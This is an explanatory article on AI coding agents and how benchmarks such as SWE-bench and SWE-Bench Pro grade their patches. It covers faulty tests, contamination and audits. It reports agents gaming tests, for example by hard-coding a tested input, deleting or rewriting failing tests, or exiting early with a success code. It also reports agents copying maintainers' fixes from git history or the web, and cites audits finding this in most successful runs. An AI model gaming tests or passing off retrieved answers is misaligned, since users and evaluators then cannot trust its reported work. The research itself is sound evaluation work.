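# AI agents that change whole code repositories on request: evidence on correctness, test gaming and reliability

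## How a coding agent changes a repository and how its work is graded

A coding agent is a program that changes software on request. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary code lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The user describes what the software should do, often by providing a bug report, and the agent works out which parts of the project to change. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way.

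The agent works on a repository, which contains all the files of a project and a record of their earlier versions, usually kept with git. A set of proposed edits is called a patch. On GitHub, a site that hosts much open-source software, a contributor submits a patch to the project's maintainers as a pull request, and the maintainers merge it if they want it. Users report faults and request features in tickets called issues. Many projects also have automated tests, which are short programs that run part of the software with a chosen input and check the result.

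Tests are easy to run and either pass or fail, so agents use them to check their work and researchers use them to score agents. But a test checks only the cases its author wrote down. Tests can pass code that doesn't do what the user asked, and they can also reject code that does.

### From request to finished patch

Take a small job. A function called `parse_date` reads dates written like 2026-03-14, and the user wants it to read 14/03/2026 as well. In Codex, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the software around the model first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and, last, the request. The model's reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as list a directory. If it is a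 tool call, the surrounding software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. For the date parser, the calls might go like this:

1. Search the repository for `parse_date` and open the file that defines it.
2. Look for other code that uses it, and find a web form that rejects any date with a slash in it.
3. Edit both files.
4. Run the project's tests and read the output, which shows an error in the new code.
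5. Edit again and run the tests again, this time without errors.
6. Write a closing message to the user: the parser now accepts both formats.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups such steps into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A long job can take hundreds of calls, and the prompt grows with each one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

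Only the model determines when the loop reaches step 6. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) presents the loop as a ten-line algorithm that ends at the first reply with no tool call. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary Claude Code session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Developers can add further checks, but in the basic loop "finished" means only that the model has stopped calling tools. The tests in steps 4 and 5 don't determine whether the work is finished either. They are visible tests, which the agent can read and run while it works, and can usually edit.

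### The model and the harness

Researchers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The model only turns text into text, so the harness makes every change to a file. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model one tool, a command line, and never trims the message history. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing, a long set of standing instructions, and automatic trimming of the history.

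A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. The harness seems to matter less now that models have improved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 results on one set of tasks that ranged from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a better one. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven newer models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. No harness came out ahead across the models. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same setup, 13% at the median. Some pairings still showed large gaps. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one model and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another. The choice of harness also changed costs by a factor of three or four for one model, but by under 10% for others.

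Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found much the same with three models with public weights. Across three harnesses, two of the models' scores varied by less than 2 points and the third's by 7.5. The harness can still matter a lot when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, cut the window to 20,480 tokens (word fragments) and compared two configurations of one harness. The configuration that shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work produced 72 complete solutions out of 169, compared with 43 for the other.

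### How an old fix becomes a graded task

To measure agents, researchers need many tasks with known answers, which they can find in the history of open-source projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used that history to build *SWE-bench*, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then split each pull request into a test patch, containing the edits to files with a word like "test" in their path, and a reference patch, containing the remaining edits, which are the human fix.

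Next they reset the project to its state just before the fix, applied the test patch alone and ran the tests. Then they applied the reference patch and ran the tests again. Comparing the two runs gives the two groups of tests that decide every grade:

- `FAIL_TO_PASS` tests fail before the fix and pass after it. They stand for the behaviour the issue asks for.
- `PASS_TO_PASS` tests pass both times. They guard what already worked.

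Pull requests that yielded no `FAIL_TO_PASS` test were excluded. So were those whose tests called functions or classes that the fix introduced, because nobody could reliably guess the new names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the repository in its earlier state and the text of the issue. It sees neither patch, so it is graded on hidden tests. To grade the work, the benchmark's software takes a fresh copy of the old repository, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that never ran counts as a failure. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks one old test therefore scores the same as an empty patch. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

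These tasks are usually small. The median issue is 140 words long, and the median fix changes about 15 lines in a single function, although the codebase has nearly 1,900 files. In 60% of tasks there is exactly one `FAIL_TO_PASS` test, so a single test determines whether the agent is judged to have solved the problem. The median task also has 51 `PASS_TO_PASS` tests, but Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grading uses only the test files that the original pull request touched. Damage elsewhere in the project can therefore go unnoticed. Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that running tests is not enough to guarantee that generated code performs reliably.

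The best system in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It received the issue and some files that a search tool had selected, then wrote one patch, so it was not yet an agent in the present sense.

Some of those failures came from flaws in the benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers labelling each one. They rated how vague the issue was and whether the `FAIL_TO_PASS` tests would reject valid solutions. A severe rating from any of the three was enough to exclude a task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified.

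One rejected task came from a user of the library scikit-learn, who had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the function to issue a deprecation warning in one exact wording, which came from a pull request discussion that the agent could not see.

Developers rated every task for tests that were too strict, but the screening caught tests that were too lax only if somebody flagged them in a free-text box. The resulting set of tasks was also fairly narrow. Brand and Denain report that developers judged that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour, and that nearly half of all the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django.

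Verified is no longer a useful measure of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions appear in training data, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Like Verified, SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from project histories and grades solutions with hidden tests, but the tasks are longer and include written requirements along with the problem statement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code resolves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version that Dan and colleagues released in October 2026.

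### One request, three patches

Suppose the date parser is a benchmark task. The issue reads, "`parse_date` accepts 2026-03-14. Please make it accept DD/MM/YYYY as well." There are two hidden tests. The first checks that `parse_date` reads 2026-03-14 as 14 March. It already passes, so it is a `PASS_TO_PASS` test. The second checks that `parse_date` reads 14/3/2026 as the same day. It fails until someone changes the parser, so it is the `FAIL_TO_PASS` test. Three agents submit patches, none of which changes how the old format is parsed.

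| Patch | How it reads a date with slashes | 14/3/2026 (tested) | 05/04/2026 (untested) | Grade | Does what the issue asks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day first, one or two digits | 14 March | 5 April | Pass | Yes |
| B | Month first, swapped if the first number is over 12 | 14 March | 4 May | Pass | No |
| C | Day first, exactly two digits | Error | 5 April | Fail | Yes |

Patch B is a false pass, meaning that it passes the grading tests but does not do what the issue asks. The test date contains a 14, which cannot be a month, so the swap corrects it. But Patch B gets nearly every date in the first twelve days of a month wrong.

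Patch C is a false fail because the tests reject it even though it does what the issue asks. It applies the DD/MM/YYYY format strictly, but the test uses a month without the leading zero, which the human fix and patch A happen to accept.

An agent can also get a pass without doing the intended work. This is test gaming, which the research literature calls reward hacking. If the agent had access to the hidden test, it could add a line that returns 14 March whenever the input is exactly 14/3/2026. It could also delete or rewrite a test that its code fails, or make the test program exit early with a success code. Gui lists all of these as known methods and studies another, in which the agent retrieves the maintainers' own fix from the repository's stored history.

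Test gaming and false passes overlap but are not the same. A false pass like Patch B may be an honest mistake. A copied fix may be good code, but passing the tests with it doesn't show whether the agent could have written the fix itself.

### From intent to code

A written request and a set of tests come between what a user wants and the code they receive, and a mismatch can arise between any one of these and the next.

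A written request may not capture what the user intends. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function to "remove duplicates" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of each value and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every value that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A model will typically write the first version, and the code will look fine, but only the user can say whether it is wrong. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by treating the written request, the declared intent, as the standard.

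The tests may not capture the request. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Lahiri names the two halves of that condition separately, calling a specification sound if it rejects no correct program and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. Unsound tests produce false fails, and incomplete tests produce false passes. The date parser's single test for the new format is both unsound and incomplete.

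Such mismatches are likely because of how SWE-bench tasks are made. The hidden tests come from the same pull request as the original fix and were not written to judge other solutions. They can therefore check details of that fix that the issue never mentions, such as the scikit-learn warning.

Finally, code can pass the tests without doing what the user asked. Any finite set of tests leaves most inputs unchecked, and many different programs can pass it. Test gaming can also produce code that passes without fulfilling the request. Correct code can fail, too, because OpenAI found that a badly configured environment sometimes made tests fail regardless of the solution. Outside benchmarks, users often have no hidden tests, only visible ones, some of which the agent may have written itself.

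Developers also use tests like these to train models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on repository tasks. The reward was the share of hidden tests of the requested behaviour that passed, or zero if any test of existing behaviour failed.

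## Tests that reject correct code and tests that accept wrong code

A faulty hidden test can distort both an agent's score and its training. Tests that reject correct code are easier to find than tests that accept wrong code, because people eventually inspect a task that strong agents keep failing but have little reason to inspect one that every agent passes.

### Correct patches that fail

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising only slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Its researchers selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged.

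The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that was not requested in the issue. Another 5.1% had other faults.

In one example, a user asked for the diagram generator in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints. The maintainers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that does everything the user asked can still make the test file crash before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the 2024 screening removed this one.

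Another example comes from the mathematics library sympy, whose maintainers fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request. The benchmark task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but still failed the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with. It equals 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no fair solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best systems had already scored 80.9%. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 passed those consistently, so their tests do accept some patches, but they may also accept incorrect ones.

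In the 2025 review published by Epoch AI, Brand and Denain had called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low". This is closer to OpenAI's result than it sounds, because faults in a sixth of the tasks matter little when agents score 40% but a great deal when they score 80%.

### What models remember

A model that has seen the maintainers' fix can pass a test that is unfair to models that haven't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning includes a remark that Django may have added it "around 4.1 or 4.2".

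To assess contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns to find a prompt that revealed it. GPT-5 was given the answers, so a separate judge model checked whether it had leaked them in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini produced both when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate.

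In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate models' memory from their skill. They gave each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, with no access to the repository. Human experts then judged whether the answers contained details the model had not been given. Every model showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and produced code from the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure may overstate recall, because it counts naming the right file, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes guess.

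Their main experiment changed the repository instead. They did four things:

- reworded the issue;
- renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`;
- shuffled the order of definitions within files;
- rewrote code near the bug without changing what it does.

Software between the agent and the repository translated the invented names back, so the original tests could still grade the patch. With all four changes, the scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

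The changes might lower scores simply by making the code harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that appeared after its release, and it scored 17.27% with and without the changes. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it comes from one model and 19 solved tasks. The drop is also hard to interpret. Familiarity with Django helps any developer who works on it, and losing that familiarity isn't the same as losing a memorised answer. A model that remembers the logic of a fix could also still apply it under new names. The drop therefore shows that familiarity helps, but not how many solutions came from memory.

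### SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to be harder and less exposed to contamination. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 repositories with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which the team expected to keep the code out of commercial training data. Two private sets contain 858 tasks from 12 other repositories and 276 tasks from 18 startup codebases. The team left out small edits, so the average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files.

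Each task's written requirements are meant to prevent false fails. They are based on what the tests check, so if a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements are supposed to include that message. Where necessary, the task also names the classes and functions that the tests call.

Without these additions, the share of public tasks that GPT-5 resolved fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's share fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting correct solutions. Some of it may instead come from losing the detailed list of requirements, which also tells the agent what to build.

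The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, an independent reviewer advised against switching to it. The reviewer had gone through 100 random tasks with Claude's help and complained mainly that the tests were too lax. In one task, users must be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this requirement. The reviewer also found tests that fail a correct patch, because they come from a version of the program flipt with a bug that made the operator "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of".

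OpenAI's own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

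The faults fell into four main types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.

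In one case, the agent has to write table-of-contents entries in Markdown. The prompt specifies the format, including the spacing, and its examples begin with one space. The hidden test requires two spaces, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail the test.

The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts every attempt produces no such records.

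### A top score higher than the share of fair tasks

OpenAI reported that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, but looser limits on turns and spending probably account for part of the rise. The starting figure matches the score that Deng and colleagues give for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and two dollars per task. At high effort, the same model scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in the paper's main results.

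The final top score of 80.3% is also odd because it exceeds the share of tasks without faults that could fail correct code. A low-coverage test doesn't stop a correct patch from passing, so those tasks can be subtracted from the faulty total. By the agent-assisted count, that leaves 27.4 − 4.1 = 23.3% of tasks with faults that could fail correct code, and 76.7% without. By the engineers' count, it leaves 34.1 − 9.4 = 24.7% with such faults and 75.3% without.

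Even a model that passed every fair task must also have passed about 26 to 36 of the unfair ones. If it instead passed 95% of the fair tasks, the agent-assisted count implies that it passed about 54 of the unfair ones, or nearly a third.

Part of the explanation is that agents could still pass some "broken" tasks. A missing requirement may have only a few plausible readings, and an agent can guess the right one, sometimes by following conventions elsewhere in the code. Dan and colleagues found some evidence of this when they repaired the benchmark. Of 27 tasks whose instructions they corrected, nine had each been passed by at least one setup before the correction, and every setup had failed the other 18.

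Memorized fixes could account for more of the excess, although OpenAI found that contamination was rarer on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Agents also sometimes looked up the existing fix during a run, which a later section covers. Reviewers can also be wrong about which tasks are broken. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check 200 tasks flagged in their own audits, the engineers found that the reported problem was not real in 45.

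Their repair took 23 engineers 404 hours. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The most common faults were in the grading software or its environment (247 tasks), followed by unstated requirements (141). In one task, every correct patch had to update a sample configuration file that the hidden test patch also changed. The old grader couldn't apply its test patch over the agent's edit, so it marked the solution as failed. Clashes of this kind caused 44 failed runs in total across two models.

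In its main round of instruction edits, the team validated each edit by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the maintainers' fix write a solution from the edited instructions. The team accepted the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

The 99.4% top score on the repaired set suggests that many of the earlier failures were false fails, although newer models and the removal of 89 tasks also raised the score. The repair did much less to prevent false passes, because the engineers added only one new check to the tests. They discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests. One of these asked for a cache, a store of recent results, and an agent could have passed with a read function that never finds anything and a write function that does nothing.

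### Wrong patches that pass

To find a false pass, researchers have to look for an input on which a passing patch goes wrong. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on both the maintainers' fix and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers read the code wherever the results differed.

The researchers found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. In one, a user wanted the plotting library seaborn to handle missing values in two lists of numbers, x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. This happens when only x has a missing value, but the original test had values missing from both lists, so it didn't catch the error. They also found that the benchmark's software misread some test names in its own logs. After correcting both problems,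 they counted 345 wrong patches that had passed on two subsets of SWE-bench.

UTBoost's new tests affected only 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, searched harder. Their method works like this:

1. A language model reads the issue, the maintainers' fix and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the fix, such as an exact error message.
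2. A program traces which lines affect the changed code or depend on it. The model adds tests for any of those lines that no test has yet run.
3. The model writes variants of the fix that contain a subtle mistake but still pass the original tests. Researchers call these mutants.
4. Three language models vote on whether each variant concerns the issue and whether it behaves the same as the fix.
5. If a wrong variant passes the new tests, the model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent variant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

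Patch B from the date parser example is a false pass that usually reads dates month first. Step 3 should produce mistakes like this, and step 5 would then add a test with a date like 05/04/2026. Patch C, the false fail that requires two-digit months, shows why the method also loosens tests.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The deliberately wrong variants caused only part of the drop in scores. The first batch of extra tests lowered the average score by 10.3 points, and the complete method lowered it by 14.6.

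Yu and colleagues then read 100 of the rejected patches. In their conference slides, they classify 46% as logic errors and 29% as incomplete fixes, where the agent handled the main case but missed related ones. Another 13% involve confusion between data types, and 12% involve mistakes with boundary cases such as empty inputs. The preprint instead gives 47% for logic errors and 35% for incomplete fixes.

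It is sometimes debatable whether a rejected patch is wrong. One Django task was to change how the software passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The new method accepts only text, so the maintainers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion. They work when the password is text but fail when it is set as a number. A careful developer would probably include the conversion, but the request as summarised in the paper doesn't mention it.

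New tests can also have the fault that OpenAI found in the old ones. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the maintainers' fix. They corrected those tests, and the 19.78% figure includes the corrections. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the count to 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the original total.

Harder tasks didn't have better tests. The method found false passes in 97 of 150 sampled SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed.

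### Different audits, different rates

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the patch that an agent submitted. An auditing agent divides the request into separate requirements, looks for ways the patch may not meet them, and writes a test for each suspected failure. A test counts only if the maintainers' fix passes it and the agent's patch fails it. A second agent then decides whether the user asked for the tested behaviour, based on the request and not the fix.

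Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, 34.4% were rejected. That average mostly reflects DeepSWE, which has hand-written tests and supplied nearly two-thirds of the runs. On SWE-Bench Verified, only 7.6% of GPT-5.6's passing patches were rejected, compared with 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro.

The 7.6% is far below the 19.78% from SWE-ABS on the same benchmark, perhaps partly because SWE-ABS covered older and often weaker agents. The standards also differ, because SWE-ABS takes the expected results from the maintainers' fix. When Yao and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS method to three other benchmarks, their full audit confirmed only about half of the method's rejections.

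In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested how many of 49 Verified tasks would accept a deliberately wrong patch. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first lines of the maintainers' fix, and told it to pass the tests without solving the issue. One of its patches for Django passed even though it returned the word "memoryview" whatever data it received.

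The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of the tasks accepted a wrong patch. Rajan then compared each successful patch with the maintainers' fix and, where the code differed, ran both on new inputs. On three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the only patches that had passed were the real fix, so the corrected figure is 22.4%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure averages 57.8% over three runs, or 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the issue states.

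The first version also reported that 134 systems scored 14.1 points higher on the vulnerable tasks than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Rajan has since found that random sets of tasks produce a gap that large 8% of the time, and that removing the three mistaken tasks reduces the gap to 7.6 points. The tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit show a larger gap of 28.6 points. Most of that gap arises because a task that nobody can pass cannot count as vulnerable. When Rajan pooled three runs and allowed for this, a modest effect remained (p = 0.014).

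The tests in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro also accept some wrong code. Sonnet 5.5 found a wrong patch that passes the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. A score of 99.4% could therefore include some false passes, although this result doesn't mean that ordinary agents submit such patches.

Rajan also checked patches that agents had submitted as genuine attempts. Of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That is far below the rate in TestJack, where Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE.

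The two audits' figures are closer before differences in behavior are judged to be mistakes. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions state. Two language models both judged 47 of these wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a lower bound. The audits used different runs and models, so the comparison is loose, but much of the gap probably comes from deciding which differences are mistakes. Both audits left that decision to language models.

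In a separate review, a model examined 873 passing patches from the training data of an agent called SWE-agent-LM-32B and classified 6.9% of them as wrong fixes. One of these removed a login service's check for a secure connection.

### From a score to the share of correct patches

The two kinds of error pull a score in opposite directions. Let S be the score and p the true share of patches that are correct. Let a be the chance that a wrong patch passes, and b the chance that a correct patch fails. Then:

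S = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts the correct patches that pass, and the second counts the wrong patches that pass.

Suppose the score is 80%, one in five passing patches is wrong, and no correct patch fails, so b is zero. Out of 100 patches, 80 pass, of which 64 are correct and 16 are wrong. These 64 are the only correct patches, so p is 64%. The 20 patches that fail are all wrong, which brings the number of wrong patches to 36. Of those, 16 pass, so a is 44%.

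Sixteen wrong patches passed the tests. They make up one in five of the 80 passes, which shows how far to trust a pass, and 44% of the 36 wrong patches, which shows how often the tests miss a mistake (a).

The share of passing patches that are wrong depends heavily on how good the agent is. If tests accept 44% of wrong patches, fewer than 5% of passes are wrong for an agent that gets 90% of tasks right, compared with 64% for an agent that gets 20% right. The one-in-five result for the agents of 2025 therefore does not apply to a much stronger model.

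The counts from TestJack make the difference visible. The last column assumes, as before, that no correct patch failed.

| Benchmark | Runs | Passes | Passes rejected by the audit | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of wrong patches that pass (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
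| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of passes that are wrong varies sevenfold, while a hardly changes. Yao and colleagues used the same model and harness on Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, so those two rows are the fairest comparison. On these figures, the two benchmarks' tests miss mistakes about equally often, and a pass on SWE-Bench Pro is less trustworthy mainly because the model made more mistakes there. In reality b was not zero, especially on SWE-Bench Pro. Some failed patches must have been correct, so the true values of a are higher than the table shows.

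False fails also change the estimate of p. If the tests in the 80% example, with its 16 wrong passes and 64 correct ones, also reject one correct patch in ten, the 64 are 90% of all the correct patches, so p is 71%. If the tests reject one correct patch in five, p is 80%, the same as the score. The 16 wrong patches that pass then offset the 16 correct patches that fail, so the score is right even though the tests grade 32 of the 100 patches wrongly.

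## Finding the existing fix instead of working it out

An agent that finds the maintainers' fix during the run and copies it will pass even fair tests, so repairing a benchmark's tests doesn't solve this problem. SWE-bench and its successors are vulnerable because their tasks are repairs that somebody has already made in public projects. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Unlike training-data contamination, it can happen even on a task that appeared after the model's release.

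### Where an agent can find the fix

The fix may be in the agent's copy of the repository. Gui explains that resetting a project to the version before the fix only moves a pointer. The later versions stay in git's storage until a clean-up deletes them, so an agent that browses the history can come across the fix and a message describing it. Users reported this leak in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual.

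Agents may also find other copies of the code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a model that restored missing code from a leftover build folder in one task and from a second source folder in another.

With internet access, the agent can read the merged pull request or the project's current source. It can also install a newer release of the package it has to repair and read the code there. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training the model of that name, gives examples of all three. In a task from the Python testing tool pytest, the agent installed a later version and read its source to check for "a more recent fix".

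In 2025, agents rarely succeeded by finding the existing fix. CAISI searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, where agents had internet access, and found that o3 had used newer code to write a passing patch on two of 498 tasks. It found no such cases for four other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The search tool could miss cases, so these are minimum counts.

### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

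The numbers were very different by June 2026, when Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor had a second model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro and judge whether the agent had retrieved a known answer. The second model saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed.

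The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the repository's later history.

Agents sometimes found clues by accident. In a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem, which encouraged it to look for that solution.

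Cursor then repeated the tests after replacing each project's history with a single starting version and blocking internet access except to a list of package registries. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus used a retrieved fix in 63% of its passes (about 400 of 640), but the stricter setup lowered its score by only 14 points, or about 100 passes. Opus could therefore apparently solve around three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Dan and colleagues found a similar share while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and 237 of those (68%) still passed with GitHub blocked.

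Even the 14 points may overstate how far copying had replaced skill. A copied fix passes even the benchmark's unfair tests, which can reject other correct patches, so some of the patches that failed in the strict setup may have been correct.

The strict setup could also lower scores by removing earlier history and online documentation, which engineers legitimately use. This effect is probably small, because Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. The package registries stayed open, though, so agents may still have been able to read newer releases.

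Cursor printed detailed scores only for SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. These are six of the 18 configurations:

| Model and effort setting | Standard setup | Strict setup | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
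| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 is 14.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard setup and 6.0 points ahead in the strict setup, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to the answers. The GPT models had smaller gaps, between 1.1 and 3.8 points across five configurations.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its model, Composer, competes with the others in the study, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench. But the results are worst for Composer, which had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro and went from ninth place to last on SWE-bench Multilingual.

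The size of the gap also depends on the setup. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58% on SWE-Bench Pro when only the repository's later history was removed, whereas Cursor measured a drop of under a point. Instructions probably explain some of the difference. In the same paper, one smaller model that was told to inspect the project's history scored 17 points higher when the later history was available than when it wasn't. Jain also observed more attempts to retrieve fixes when the model was prompted to keep working without stopping.

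### A jump over a weekend and a corrected score

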